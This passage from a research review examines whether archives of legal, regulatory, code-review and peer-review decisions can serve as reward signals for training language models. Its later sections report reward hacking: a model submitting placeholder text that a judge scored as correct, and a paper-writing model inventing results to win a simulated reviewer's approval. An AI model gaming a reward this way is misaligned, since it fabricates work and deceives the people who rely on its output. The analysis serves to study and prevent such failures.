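Other training methods for legal models do not base the reward on who won the case. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes simple rules that reward a model for using the correct document format and for reasoning before it answers. These rules are easy to check, but a badly argued brief can satisfy both. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal rules into a formal language so that a proof-checking program can score the model's output. This removes the problem of unrepresentative cases. But the program cannot check whether the translation captures what a word like "reasonable" means in practice, so somebody still has to decide that.

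In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for relying on the documents provided and for declining to answer when they are insufficient. A careful lawyer needs both habits, whoever wins the case. The researchers started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they assembled three sets of passages that included the one with the answer and three from which they had removed it. Four language models answered every version, and another model judged the answers. When the necessary passage was missing, a refusal ranked above any attempt to answer. When it was present, answers were ranked first by how well the passages supported them, then by correctness and completeness. This produced 1,220 preference pairs.

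Length distorted the scores. A common way to score an answer is to add up the log probabilities the model gives to its tokens. If the average is −0.5 per token, a 20-token refusal scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100, so the refusal scores higher just because it is shorter. Franzone and colleagues balanced the lengths in the training data and, on their legal test, averaged the score per token. Their best configuration, which also used general preference pairs, improved accuracy by 25.6 percentage points over the untrained model. Training mainly on Victorian criminal law also raised accuracy on 100 US housing-law questions by 16.2 points. Grounding may therefore transfer between legal systems more easily than a tribunal's pattern of winners, though 100 questions is a small sample.

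*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing models judge legal answers, using 1,331 annotator-verified pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer in 86.9% of pairs, and the best specially trained reward model did so in 78.3%. GPT-5.5 was right on 93.0% of the pairs that tested legal knowledge, but on only 73.0% of those that involved predicting court sentences and other decisions. Showing Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer raised its accuracy on the decision pairs from 87.5% to 96.1%.

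### Whether predicting rulings teaches legal reasoning

A model can forecast a ruling correctly for reasons that no court would accept, such as the petitioner's identity. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do, and by that definition a model that forecasts rulings well has learned the law. But a lawyer also has to explain why a rule applies.

Lera and colleagues' model predicts case outcomes without using legal argument. Its five most influential inputs were all win rates in similar earlier cases. They compare this to how lawyers reason by analogy, but the resemblance is only partial, because a lawyer who relies on a precedent has to say which similarities matter in law, while the model only measures how close two texts are. The model's extra information also stopped helping in the hardest cases, where legal argument should matter most.

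Outcome rewards probably teach models some law. Kang and colleagues' models learned which articles support which charges. Three legal experts, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated the reasoning higher after reinforcement learning. But the facts in those cases were mostly settled, and the charges were routine. On cases with several defendants, the seven-billion-parameter model's F1 score for charges fell from 0.928 to 0.724.

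Kang and colleagues changed a fact that should alter the outcome. A stricter test would also include separate edits to details that predict the outcome but have no legal relevance, such as the name of a frequent petitioner or the tone in which the judge describes a witness. A model that has learned legal reasoning should change its answer only when the legally relevant fact changes.

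## Rulemaking comments and pull requests, where the group predicts the decision

For both rulemaking comments and pull requests, the best predictor of the outcome is where someone submitted the text. Patent examiners and conference venues had a similar effect. Here, the place of submission accounts for most of what the models first appeared to have learned.

### How an agency's answer becomes a label

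When a US federal agency wants to change a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal and invites the public to comment. It keeps the proposal and the comments in a file called a *docket*. If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with an introduction, the *preamble*, which answers the comments. Suppose a dairy cooperative complains that a proposed labelling rule gives small producers too little time to comply. The agency might agree and extend the deadline, or explain why it disagrees and keep the deadline.

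Spangher and colleagues used language models to turn each answer in these preambles into a row recording the comment, the type of response and whether the agency changed the rule. This gave 205,622 rows from 40 agencies. A program then searched for each original comment by agency, docket and the first 120 characters of text. Of about 7.9 million longer comments, fewer than one in 200 received a full set of labels. The researchers drew their test sample from 22 agencies and derived three labels.

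| Label | 1 | 0 | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed | Most matched responses record a change | Most record none | 7,084 |
| Agency agreed | Most accept or agree with the comment | Most disagree | 5,046 |
| Response given | At least one matched response | No matched response | 9,521 |

They dropped a fourth label, which was 1 if any response recorded a change, because it favoured comments with many matched responses. If each response independently had a 20% chance of recording a change, a comment with one response would have a 20% chance of being labelled 1, and a comment with five would have a 67% chance. The number of responses alone predicted this label with an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.589 for the majority version.

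A zero for "response given" doesn't reliably show that the agency ignored the comment. The agency may have answered it in a passage covering many similar letters, or the program may have failed to match the comment to its response. Spangher and colleagues don't know how many responses their extraction missed. In one check, switching to a different set of response files raised the share of successful matches from about 24% to 93.7%, so the choice of file alone can cause many answered comments to be labeled unanswered. As with conference papers that title matching missed, the ranking still holds if every answered comment is equally likely to be matched. That seems unlikely here, since an agency is more likely to single out a trade association's letter than one of several thousand identical ones.

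### A score that depended on the docket

A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters predicted whether the rule changed. Its AUC was 0.893 when comments from the same docket could appear in both the training and test data, but fell to 0.602 when Spangher and colleagues kept each docket's comments in only one of the two. Predicting from the number of characters in the comment alone gives an AUC of 0.595, and neither a bank of 198 written criteria nor a set of simple programs did better.

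The high score comes from recognizing which rule a comment is about. If the agency left the catfish inspection rule unchanged, the training data contains many catfish comments labelled 0, and the model learns to give other catfish comments low scores regardless of their arguments. When the researchers compared comments within the same docket, the model ranked the successful one first 49.8% of the time, no better than chance.

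They also report that 63% of dockets with several comments had a single outcome. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because comments in a small docket often share an outcome by chance. Two comments with independent, even odds would do so half the time. The drop in AUC and the within-docket result are more convincing.

The written criteria could at least recognise an obviously good comment. Spangher and colleagues included three invented comments in every scoring batch. A detailed trade-association letter that recalculated the agency's costs scored 0.872, a moderately strong comment from a rural nurse scored 0.523, and a rant in capital letters scored 0.032. The problem is therefore probably the label, because good and bad comments both get a 0 when the agency has decided to keep its rule.

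Whether the agency agreed with a comment was the only label that showed any signal within a docket, with an AUC of 0.558. Agencies can agree with one comment and disagree with another without changing anything, so this label depends more on the comment. But its overall AUC ranged from 0.524 to 0.612 depending on how the researchers grouped the test data.

### Group splits and within-group pairs

Two invented repositories (a repository holds a project's code) illustrate the general problem. Maintainers merge nearly every pull request in Repository A and almost none in Repository B. A model ignores the code and scores every pull request from A at 0.9 and every one from B at 0.1.

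| | Repository A | Repository B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Closed without merging | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Correct answers, cut-off at 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Merged–closed pairs in the right order | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The pooled accuracy and AUC are both 0.90, but the model cannot distinguish good pull requests from bad ones within either repository. It reaches 90% accuracy in each one by always predicting that repository's more common outcome. Only the last row shows this, because each pair contains one merged and one closed pull request from the same repository, and the model gives both the same score.

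A dataset builder can check for this as follows.

1. Record which group each text belongs to, such as its repository or docket.
2. Make a group split, so that no group appears in both the training and the test data.
3. Train the model and score the test texts.
4. Inside each test group, pair every approved text with every refused one and calculate the AUC from those pairs alone.
5. Average the results over the groups. A group with only one outcome has no pairs and drops out.

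The third step alone is not enough. A model tested on an unfamiliar Repository C can't have memorised C's merge rate, but it might still predict that C is lenient because it uses the same programming language and template as A, which is lenient. Within-group pairs remove that advantage because both pull requests come from C.

The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUC = w · AUC within groups + (1 − w) · AUC between groups

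Here *w* is the share of approved–refused pairs that come from the same group. In the example, *w* is 0.18, the AUC within repositories is 0.5 and the AUC between them is 0.988, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. With 594 repositories of equal size and merge rate, fewer than one pair in 500 would come from the same repository. A pooled AUC on a large archive therefore barely measures how well the model compares work inside one project.

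Pooling can also hide a signal. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models predict whether two open pull requests will change the same file. On held-out repositories, one simple model had an AUC of 0.644 on the pooled pairs and 0.684 within repositories. Its scores were evidently more useful for comparing pairs within a project than across projects.

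### What a merge records

It is easy to label a pull request's outcome from GitHub's timestamps, but harder to establish what the label means. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counts a pull request as merged if it has a merge time, as closed without merging if it has only a closing time, and otherwise as open.

Developers often merge their own code without anyone else's approval. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from developers who use the coding agent Claude Code. The developers merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge in this sample mainly shows that the developer considered the work finished, which is a much weaker judgment than a maintainer's acceptance of a stranger's code.

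The reasons for rejection are just as mixed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. They found a clear technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Bad code could therefore account for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones it caused. Among 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections, so a reward based on merging would give the agent credit for the reviewer's help.

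Spangher and colleagues found that some merged pull requests were recorded as rejected because a bot had merged them. They now reverse the label when a title matches one of ten patterns for such cases. They also remove phrases like "do not merge" from titles, since a model could learn to predict the decision from the author's own instruction. Pull requests with that phrase had a merge rate of 7%, compared with about 86% overall. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found a smaller gap in a collection of scientific software, where maintainers merged 72% of drafts and 93% of other pull requests. In *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), pull requests with automatic merging switched on had 154 times the odds of being merged. People tend to switch it on after deciding to accept the change,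 so it is more a consequence of the decision than a predictor of it.

Because so many pull requests are merged, some high scores show little predictive skill. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted acceptance at the moment a pull request was opened, with an F1 score above 0.95. Always answering "merged" gives an F1 of 0.92 in an archive where 86% of pull requests are merged.

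### The repository's merge rate against the content

Spangher and colleagues' archive closely resembles the invented one. About 71% of its pull requests come from repositories that merge at least 85% of what they receive, and 14% come from repositories that merge less than 30%. Only about 15% come from repositories in between.

Their first analysis appeared to show that written criteria (AUC 0.734) predicted whether pull requests would be merged almost as well as a trained model (0.749). They later retracted it. They had tested the criteria on the same data they fitted them to, and that data contained thousands of duplicate entries with conflicting verdicts. The trained model's random split had put 7.6% of the texts in both the training and test sets. Predicting from each repository's merge rate alone would have scored 0.794 on that split, better than the model. When they retrained the model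 with no repository in both sets, its AUC was 0.584.

The corrected dataset has 44,751 pull requests from 594 repositories.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Repository's merge rate alone | 0.706 |
| Written criteria and automatic checks combined | 0.632 |
| Written criteria | 0.615 |
| Written criteria, unseen repositories | 0.596 |
| Written criteria, within repositories | 0.577 |

The criteria still had a small signal under the strictest comparison, doing better than chance in 69% of the repositories. The most useful criteria were sensible, such as whether the change included tests and whether those tests matched the changed code.

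A project's past decisions help predict whether it will accept AI-written code in particular. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems and found that acceptance varied more with the repository's record of merging agents' work than with any measured property of the fix. Repositories that had received pull requests from the agent but never merged one accepted 31% of the fixes, while those that had merged at least 20 accepted 70%. The paper calculates each repository's rate from decisions made before the fix arrived. Including later decisions improved the prediction, but those decisions would not have been available when the fix arrived.

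The coding agent that wrote a pull request is another group that matters, along with the repository. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, analysed 71,677 pull requests from six coding agents. Those with a line crediting a co-author merged 21.8 percentage points less often than those without. When OpenAI's Codex was excluded, those with the line merged 23.7 points more often. Codex had written half of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and seldom added the line, so the original gap mostly reflected the difference between Codex and the other agents.

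Their prediction model is a counter-example to the rulemaking result, because its AUC fell only from 0.832 to 0.807 on unseen repositories. But it used information from the whole life of a pull request, including the number of reviews. With only the information available when the pull request was opened, its AUC was 0.741, and it fell to 0.710 on unseen repositories and 0.641 on later pull requests. When they trained the full model on the other five agents and tested it on Codex, its AUC was 0.422, which is worse than chance. Good results on new repositories therefore don't guarantee good results on a new author, so the test split has to match the change that the builder expects in use.

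Some researchers instead adjust for the group with a statistical model. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives each repository its own baseline and estimates merge probabilities of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. Yu and colleagues' unadjusted figures are 65.4% for Claude and 82.9% for Codex. The samples differ, so the adjustment may not explain the whole reversal. Hua found a similar but smaller shift. Pull requests naming Claude Opus 4.8 merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming the stronger Claude Fable 5. Within the same developer and repository, the difference was only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

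### Why broken tests predict so little

Spangher and colleagues ran projects' tests before and after each change and found a surprisingly weak link between breaking tests and rejection. Maintainers closed 19.4% of the pull requests that made a passing test fail, compared with 15.4% of all pull requests. When the researchers compared pull requests only within the same repository and defined breakage more broadly, those with breakage had 1.21 times the odds of rejection. An earlier estimate of 4.0 came largely from batches of data that contained only rejected pull requests.

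Some of the failures were not real, because certain tests fail at random. In the Consul project, about 96% of the apparent breakages were false. Maintainers may also accept a failure when the change deliberately alters what the test checks.

But even a perfect test could not produce a high AUC, because breakages are so rare. For a yes-or-no warning,

AUC = (1 + share of refused cases flagged − share of accepted cases flagged) / 2

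Only 1.8% of the pull requests broke a test. If maintainers had refused all of them, the warning would have flagged 1.8 of the 15.4 refusals per 100 pull requests, or 11.7%. The AUC would be (1 + 0.117 − 0) / 2 = 0.558. With the measured precision, it is 0.503.

A test with a low AUC can therefore still be useful if it raises no false alarms. In a reward, a broken test works better as a heavy penalty than as one term in a general quality score. The large majority of pull requests break nothing, so the reward needs another way to rank them.

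### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the opposite case, in which the code passes its tests and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. It paid four maintainers of three established projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from public repositories and checks solutions with tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not solve the problem.

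That estimate allows for noise in the reviews. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divides each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. With only 47 patches, the baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins leave this out. The models also could not revise their work after feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have surpassed. The 68% may stay relevant longer than the model scores, since it shows how often the same project can give the same code a different label.

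Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that this is common in pull requests, where the author writes tests to check one particular change and they can fail a different but valid solution.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to write down the maintainers' standards in its benchmark FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Maintainers created 150 tasks from their own projects and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a solution. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so no ordinary test would have caught the fault. The solution failed because the code would go wrong if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages.

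These are elicited judgments, and collecting them takes more than 40 hours per task. Each standard belongs to a known project, so a model gains nothing by guessing which repository it is in. However, the benchmark is a vendor's own, and only the maintainers' statements support the claim that a solution meeting the criteria would be merged.

### Training on merged code

Training methods mostly use the code that maintainers merged, not their decisions to merge or reject. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept about two million after removing those that were unmerged, written by bots or otherwise unsuitable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce the changes, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions to software problems. It solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench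 Verified than the standard version of the same model. They took at most 2,000 pull requests from each repository to keep a few huge projects from dominating, and excluded every repository that appears in the benchmark.

Here merge status only determines which examples the model imitates. A repository with lenient reviewers contributes some poor examples, but the model never learns to treat the repository's identity as a sign of quality. But the experiment doesn't show how much the filter helped, because Zhu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unmerged code.

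Merged code can also serve as the reference answer in reinforcement learning. SWE-RL, a 2025 system cited in *CodeMidas* (2026), rewards a patch for resembling the one the project merged. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better results from rewarding similarity in meaning than similarity in wording. The wording-based reward worked better when it was set to zero for similarities below 0.5, where it had mostly been noise. Neither reward requires running the code, but both can penalise a good solution that differs from the one the maintainers accepted.

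A reward model trained on merge decisions would learn to predict them partly from the repository. Group-relative training removes part of this problem, because several attempts at the same task all receive the same bonus for coming from a lenient repository, and the bonus cancels out. The training signal then depends on how well the model ranks work within a project or docket. That ability was weak for pull requests and absent for the label that records whether a rule changed. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small differences that remain, so a model trained to write comments for one docket would receive full-sized updates based on noise.

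Building the comparison into the training data is safer. *Themis* (2026) trains reward models for code on more than 350,000 preferences and takes its commits (recorded code changes) from different repositories than its benchmark does. Spangher and colleagues went further in one version of their data, pairing merged and closed pull requests of similar size and date from the same repository. Before any pairing, their filters had already reduced an archive of about 141,000 pull requests to 7,776, partly by requiring at least ten pull requests of each outcome per repository and keeping equal numbers of both.

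## What happens when a model is rewarded for winning approval

A model rewarded by a scorer trained on past decisions can raise its score without producing better work, because newly written work has no recorded decision to check the score against.

### Why an accurate scorer can fail on new text

Suppose half the papers in an archive are careful work and half are careless, and the conference accepted only the careful ones. Of the careful papers, 90% compare their method with five rivals, as do 20% of the careless ones. A scorer that checks only for this comparison predicts the conference's decision correctly 85% of the time, including on papers it has never seen.

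A writing model that is now trained on rewards from this scorer learns to put a five-way comparison in every paper, with invented numbers if nothing in the training checks them. The scorer still gives each paper an 82% chance of being careful work (0.9 / 1.1), but the comparison no longer separates careful papers from the rest. The 85% accuracy held for human authors, most of whom included the comparison because they had done the work. The archive has no examples of papers written to get a high score from the scorer.

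In this way, a model can learn to pursue anything that correlated with approval. For example, a scorer like Gong and colleagues' tier predictor might reward a writer for choosing subjects that leading journals favour.

Scores also mislead when someone simply generates many texts and keeps the best. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, and a share *r* of the variation in scores comes from quality. Then, on average,

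gain in quality = r × gain in score

The highest-scoring of 100 texts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score. If *r* is 0.5, half of that lead is error. Quality still rises in this calculation, but by less than the score does. Quality can fall if the writer finds kinds of text on which the scorer makes much larger errors than it did on human work, because the highest-scoring texts are then mainly the ones it overrates most.

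### Measuring over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. The standard evidence comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could measure the "true" reward throughout. As training moved the writing model away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

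*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here *R* is the change in true reward and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. *R* peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, *R* peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and is back to zero when *d* is 7.4. The learned reward can keep rising throughout, so it doesn't show where the peak is.

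A larger archive should help, but nobody can yet calculate by how much. The 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train the writing model directly on pairs of better and worse texts, with no separate reward model. Correcting for text length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Both papers used another model's judgment as the true reward, so they are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the point at which human readers would notice a decline.

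### Research ideas scored by a citation judge

Tong and colleagues trained their idea-writers on the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. Each follow-up idea was also a title and abstract, and its reward was its win rate under the citation judge. They trained two writers, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, and used the smaller of their two main judges for both.

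Three models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on whether the trained or the untrained writer's idea had more potential impact. The larger trained writer won on 81.5% of 200 papers and the smaller one on 76.5%. The results were almost the same for papers from later in the year, so the writers had not just memorised good follow-ups to their training papers.

A control experiment suggests that citations contributed less to these results than they appear to. Tong and colleagues also trained the writers using the judge before it was trained on citation data. The larger writer then won 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later set, compared with 83.0% on the later set using the citation judge. If 50% means no improvement, the judge without citation training accounted for between 60% and 75% of the gain. The writer therefore probably learned mostly to produce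 what language models rate highly in general, and language models also graded the results.

In another test, the writer's ideas competed against ideas from the three grading models. Its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. Models tend to favour text from their own family, so this result may understate how often these graders would prefer the trained writer's ideas without that bias.

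Tong and colleagues define the ability they want as the expected future citations of a model's ideas. Nobody has measured that, and they acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. The judge was also trained on abstracts of finished papers. Researchers who claim a large improvement in such an abstract have usually run the experiment, but a proposal can include the same claim without any experiment behind it. A judge given only titles and abstracts has little way to tell the difference.

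### Papers scored by simulated reviewers

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write entire papers. Wu and colleagues use it as their example of systems that use a generated review as the reward for the paper itself.

The reviewing model learned from 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, along with their reviews and scores. It reads a paper, writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most favourable, and gives scores from 1 to 10 and a decision. On held-out papers it matched the conference's decision 74% of the time. When Weng and colleagues compared one human reviewer's score with the average of the others, it was off by 1.16 points, while the model was off by 0.92. The smaller error doesn't make the model a better reviewer, because a model can reduce its error by staying near the average, while a person's score includes that person's quirks.

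The writing model first learned from 12,696 papers that leading conferences had accepted, so it saw no rejected work. It then went through repeated rounds of training:

1. The writer receives the reference list of a recent machine-learning paper, with abstracts, and writes three papers based on it.
2. The reviewing model scores all three.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred one of a pair, and the lowest-scoring paper the other.
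4. The writer trains on these pairs, and the next round starts with new papers.

The main part of the loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model on pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · ℓ(preferred) − β · ℓ(other) − γ )

Here ℓ is the average log probability the writer gives to a paper's tokens, β is a scaling constant, and γ is the margin by which the preferred paper should lead. A second term trains the writer to reproduce the preferred paper. Without this term, the papers became repetitive and their average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

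To save time, Weng and colleagues required the writing model to invent its experimental results. The reviewing model could not check them, so making them look more convincing could only help the writing model.

The reviewing model and human readers gave very different verdicts on the outcome.

| Papers | Reviewing model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
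| All ICLR 2024 submissions | – | 5.5 |
| Recent preprints | 5.24 | – |
| Trained writer, single attempt | 5.36 | – |
| Trained writer, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist, an earlier automated system | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Training on the pairs raised the score only from 5.12 to 5.36. The jump to 7.02 came from having the smallest writer produce 100 papers and letting the reviewing model choose the best. The reviewing model scored the chosen papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, but three experts, who read ten of them each, rated them 1.6 points below accepted ICLR papers. If the experts are right that the chosen papers are worse than accepted ones, less than a fifth of the jump on the reviewing model's scale can have been real, unless the 5.36 was itself inflated.

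The comparison is rough, because other people scored the ICLR papers, and Weng and colleagues had told the three experts to look hard for flaws in the experiments. The experts did prefer the writer's papers to the AI Scientist's, so the writer had some advantage that people could see.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the writer had merely exploited its reviewing model. They trained a second reviewing model on the held-out reviews, and it gave the writer's papers 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the first. They take this as a sign of genuine research ability. However, the second model started from the same base model and learned from reviews of the same conference and year. The test can therefore rule out that the writer exploited a quirk of one reviewing model, but not a weakness that both share, such as giving credit for invented results. The paper lists the risk that the writer learns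 superficial habits that the reviewing model overrates as a limitation.

### Written criteria and the full preference model

A builder could try to avoid these problems by rewarding a model for meeting written criteria instead of for earning a high learned score. Spangher and colleagues compared two scoring models on generated text. One uses written criteria and automatic checks. The other, the full model, also learns directly from texts and people's recorded preferences.

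For each prompt, the researchers collected texts from three families of language models under six sets of instructions, such as writing casually or with literary ambition, and added texts written by people. They took the text that each scoring model ranked first and noted its rank under the other model. For a story about a necromancer, the top text under the criteria was a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue, while the top text under the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each of these texts ranked about tenth of 22 under the other model.

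Over 852 sets of stories, jokes and mathematics answers, the item the full model ranked highest stood on average at the 71st percentile of the ranking by written criteria, and the item the criteria ranked highest stood at the 69th percentile of the full model's ranking. Selecting by the criteria therefore does worse on the full model's ranking than selecting by the full model does on the criteria's, but the gap is only 2.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.2), and it was slightly reversed for mathematics answers. The paper's main text gives the two figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the gap look much larger.

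Spangher and colleagues present this as an analogue of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They did not run reinforcement learning or check either ranking against people's opinions of the generated texts. The cause of the gap is also unresolved, though it may be the criteria's coarse four-level scale.

Another result favours the written criteria. People wrote a quarter of the stories in 402 sets. The criteria ranked a human story first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the full model. If readers would also prefer the human stories, the criteria were the better guide.

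An earlier version of the experiment may matter more for training. It used 16 texts from a single model for each prompt and found no difference between the two ways of choosing. A third of the criteria gave every text in a set the same score. The scores of two separately trained preference models had a rank correlation of 0.89 across prompts but only 0.21 within a set. Group-relative reinforcement learning also compares several outputs of one model for one prompt, so much of its reward signal could be noise, even with a scorer that does well on an archive of human work.

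### Judges that approve empty or fabricated work

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a more complete failure. A model proposed research ideas and earned reward when a judge matched them to the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to submit placeholder text instead of an explanation and an answer. The judge's input included the real abstract, so the judge filled in the missing idea and recorded a match. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data and was close to the maximum by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading outputs that had received full marks, and fixed it by changing the judge.

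Language models acting as reviewers also approve work they shouldn't. *BadScientist* (2025) reports high acceptance rates for fabricated papers, and the reviewers often recommended acceptance even after raising concerns about integrity. In a case from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), changing only a paper's presentation raised it to a weak accept. The data, methods and numbers stayed the same, but three of the six weaknesses in the first review disappeared and the other three became milder.

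*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured this more broadly by having a language model rewrite papers. AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the papers became more similar to one another. A scorer trained on decisions might be harder to mislead than these prompted reviewers, but its training data would contain few fabricated papers labelled as such.

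Using several AI judges, as Tong and colleagues did, helps less than one might expect. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If every judge fits that pattern, the average of *n* judges correlates with the human score at

0.15 · √n / √(1 + 0.49 · (n − 1))

This gives 0.18 for three judges and cannot exceed 0.21, because averaging does not remove errors the judges share. These figures are for whole papers, and agreement on short proposals may differ.

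### How applicants and institutions change the archive

Human applicants can use the same writing models. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 95% of both careful and careless papers now include a five-way comparison. If reviewers keep rewarding it, the next archive's labels contain less information about care. If they stop, a scorer trained on the old archive still rewards something that no longer affects the decision. If they come to see it as a sign of machine writing, they may judge careful papers that include it more harshly. The decisions in a new archive therefore depend partly on how far the institution had adjusted to applicants' use of these models.

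According to Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, and the AAAI conference supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Some individual reviewers also generate their reviews with models. Together, these practices can create a feedback loop in which one model writes a paper, another influences the verdict, and a third learns from that verdict what to reward. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulates such a system, using language models to write or revise papers and to review them.

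Enforcing limits on language models in peer review can also produce misleading labels. The ICML 2026 conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, after it caught reviewers using language models when they had agreed not to. Because those rejections punished the reviewers' conduct, a dataset builder who labeled the papers 0 would wrongly train a scorer to treat their text as flawed.

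### Fresh decisions, audits and later outcomes

Real institutions reward presentation too. Reviewers often score it separately, and researchers learn early to write for them. Clear writing is also valuable in itself, so part of the 0.45-point gain from rewriting may be deserved. But a researcher who writes to please reviewers normally still has to run the experiments, while Weng and colleagues' writer could invent the results, draft 100 papers and put forward the one its scorer rated highest.

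The builder can also correct the scorer's mistakes if people keep judging the writer's new work. Their verdicts add the new kind of text to the archive, and the builder can retrain the scorer on them. Even a small audit can reveal a large error. If the scorer predicts that experts will accept 60 of 100 papers and they accept 40, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval around 40 runs from about 30 to 50. The builder has to repeat the audit after each round of training, because the writer's output will have shifted toward whatever the corrected scorer overrates.

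*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes how the organisers of a 2025 conference for AI-written papers combined AI and human review. They adjusted the instructions of three AI reviewers until their scores tracked past human scores at ICLR. The 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers made the final decisions. The experts could identify papers that the AI reviewers had overrated, but not good papers that fell below the cut-off, because they never received those. Sending them a few low-scoring papers chosen at random would let them check for that second kind of error.

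Later outcomes provide a check that does not depend on first impressions. Citations, which ReviewGuard uses as its reward, take years to accumulate and exist only for published work. Experiments can be much quicker. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of their model's ideas, and Weng and colleagues ran real experiments for one generated paper, using another AI system to write the code. This cost about $20 and took six hours on a single server.

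## Which archives hold usable feedback

A dataset builder can ask the same seven questions about any archive before training on it. The table lists the answers for the archives discussed so far, using ICLR as the example for conferences and the public US mortgage file as the example for loans.

| Archive | All submissions recorded? | Refusal on the merits? | Item itself decided? | Reasons attached? | Decider known, and assigned at random? | Later outcome for refused cases? | Input fixed before the decision? | Overall |
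|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | No | No refusals on record | No, the label is the journal's | Rarely | No | Only if published elsewhere | No | Weak |
| Conferences | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Reviewers anonymous, matched by subject | Only if published elsewhere | Yes, in the first version | Good |
| Patents | Nearly all | Often not | Mostly | Yes | Known; perhaps random within a team | Rarely | Yes, in the filed claims | Good for reasons, weak for grants |
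| Loans | Yes, for lenders that report | Mostly | Yes | Brief codes | Lender only; applicants choose | No | Yes, but without credit scores | Weak |
| Courts | No | Depends on the stage | Yes | Yes, at length | Usually named; random in some courts | Appeals only | Rarely | Good for reasons, weak for outcomes |
| Rulemaking comments | Mostly | No | Mostly the docket | Yes | Agency known; not random | No | Yes | Weak |
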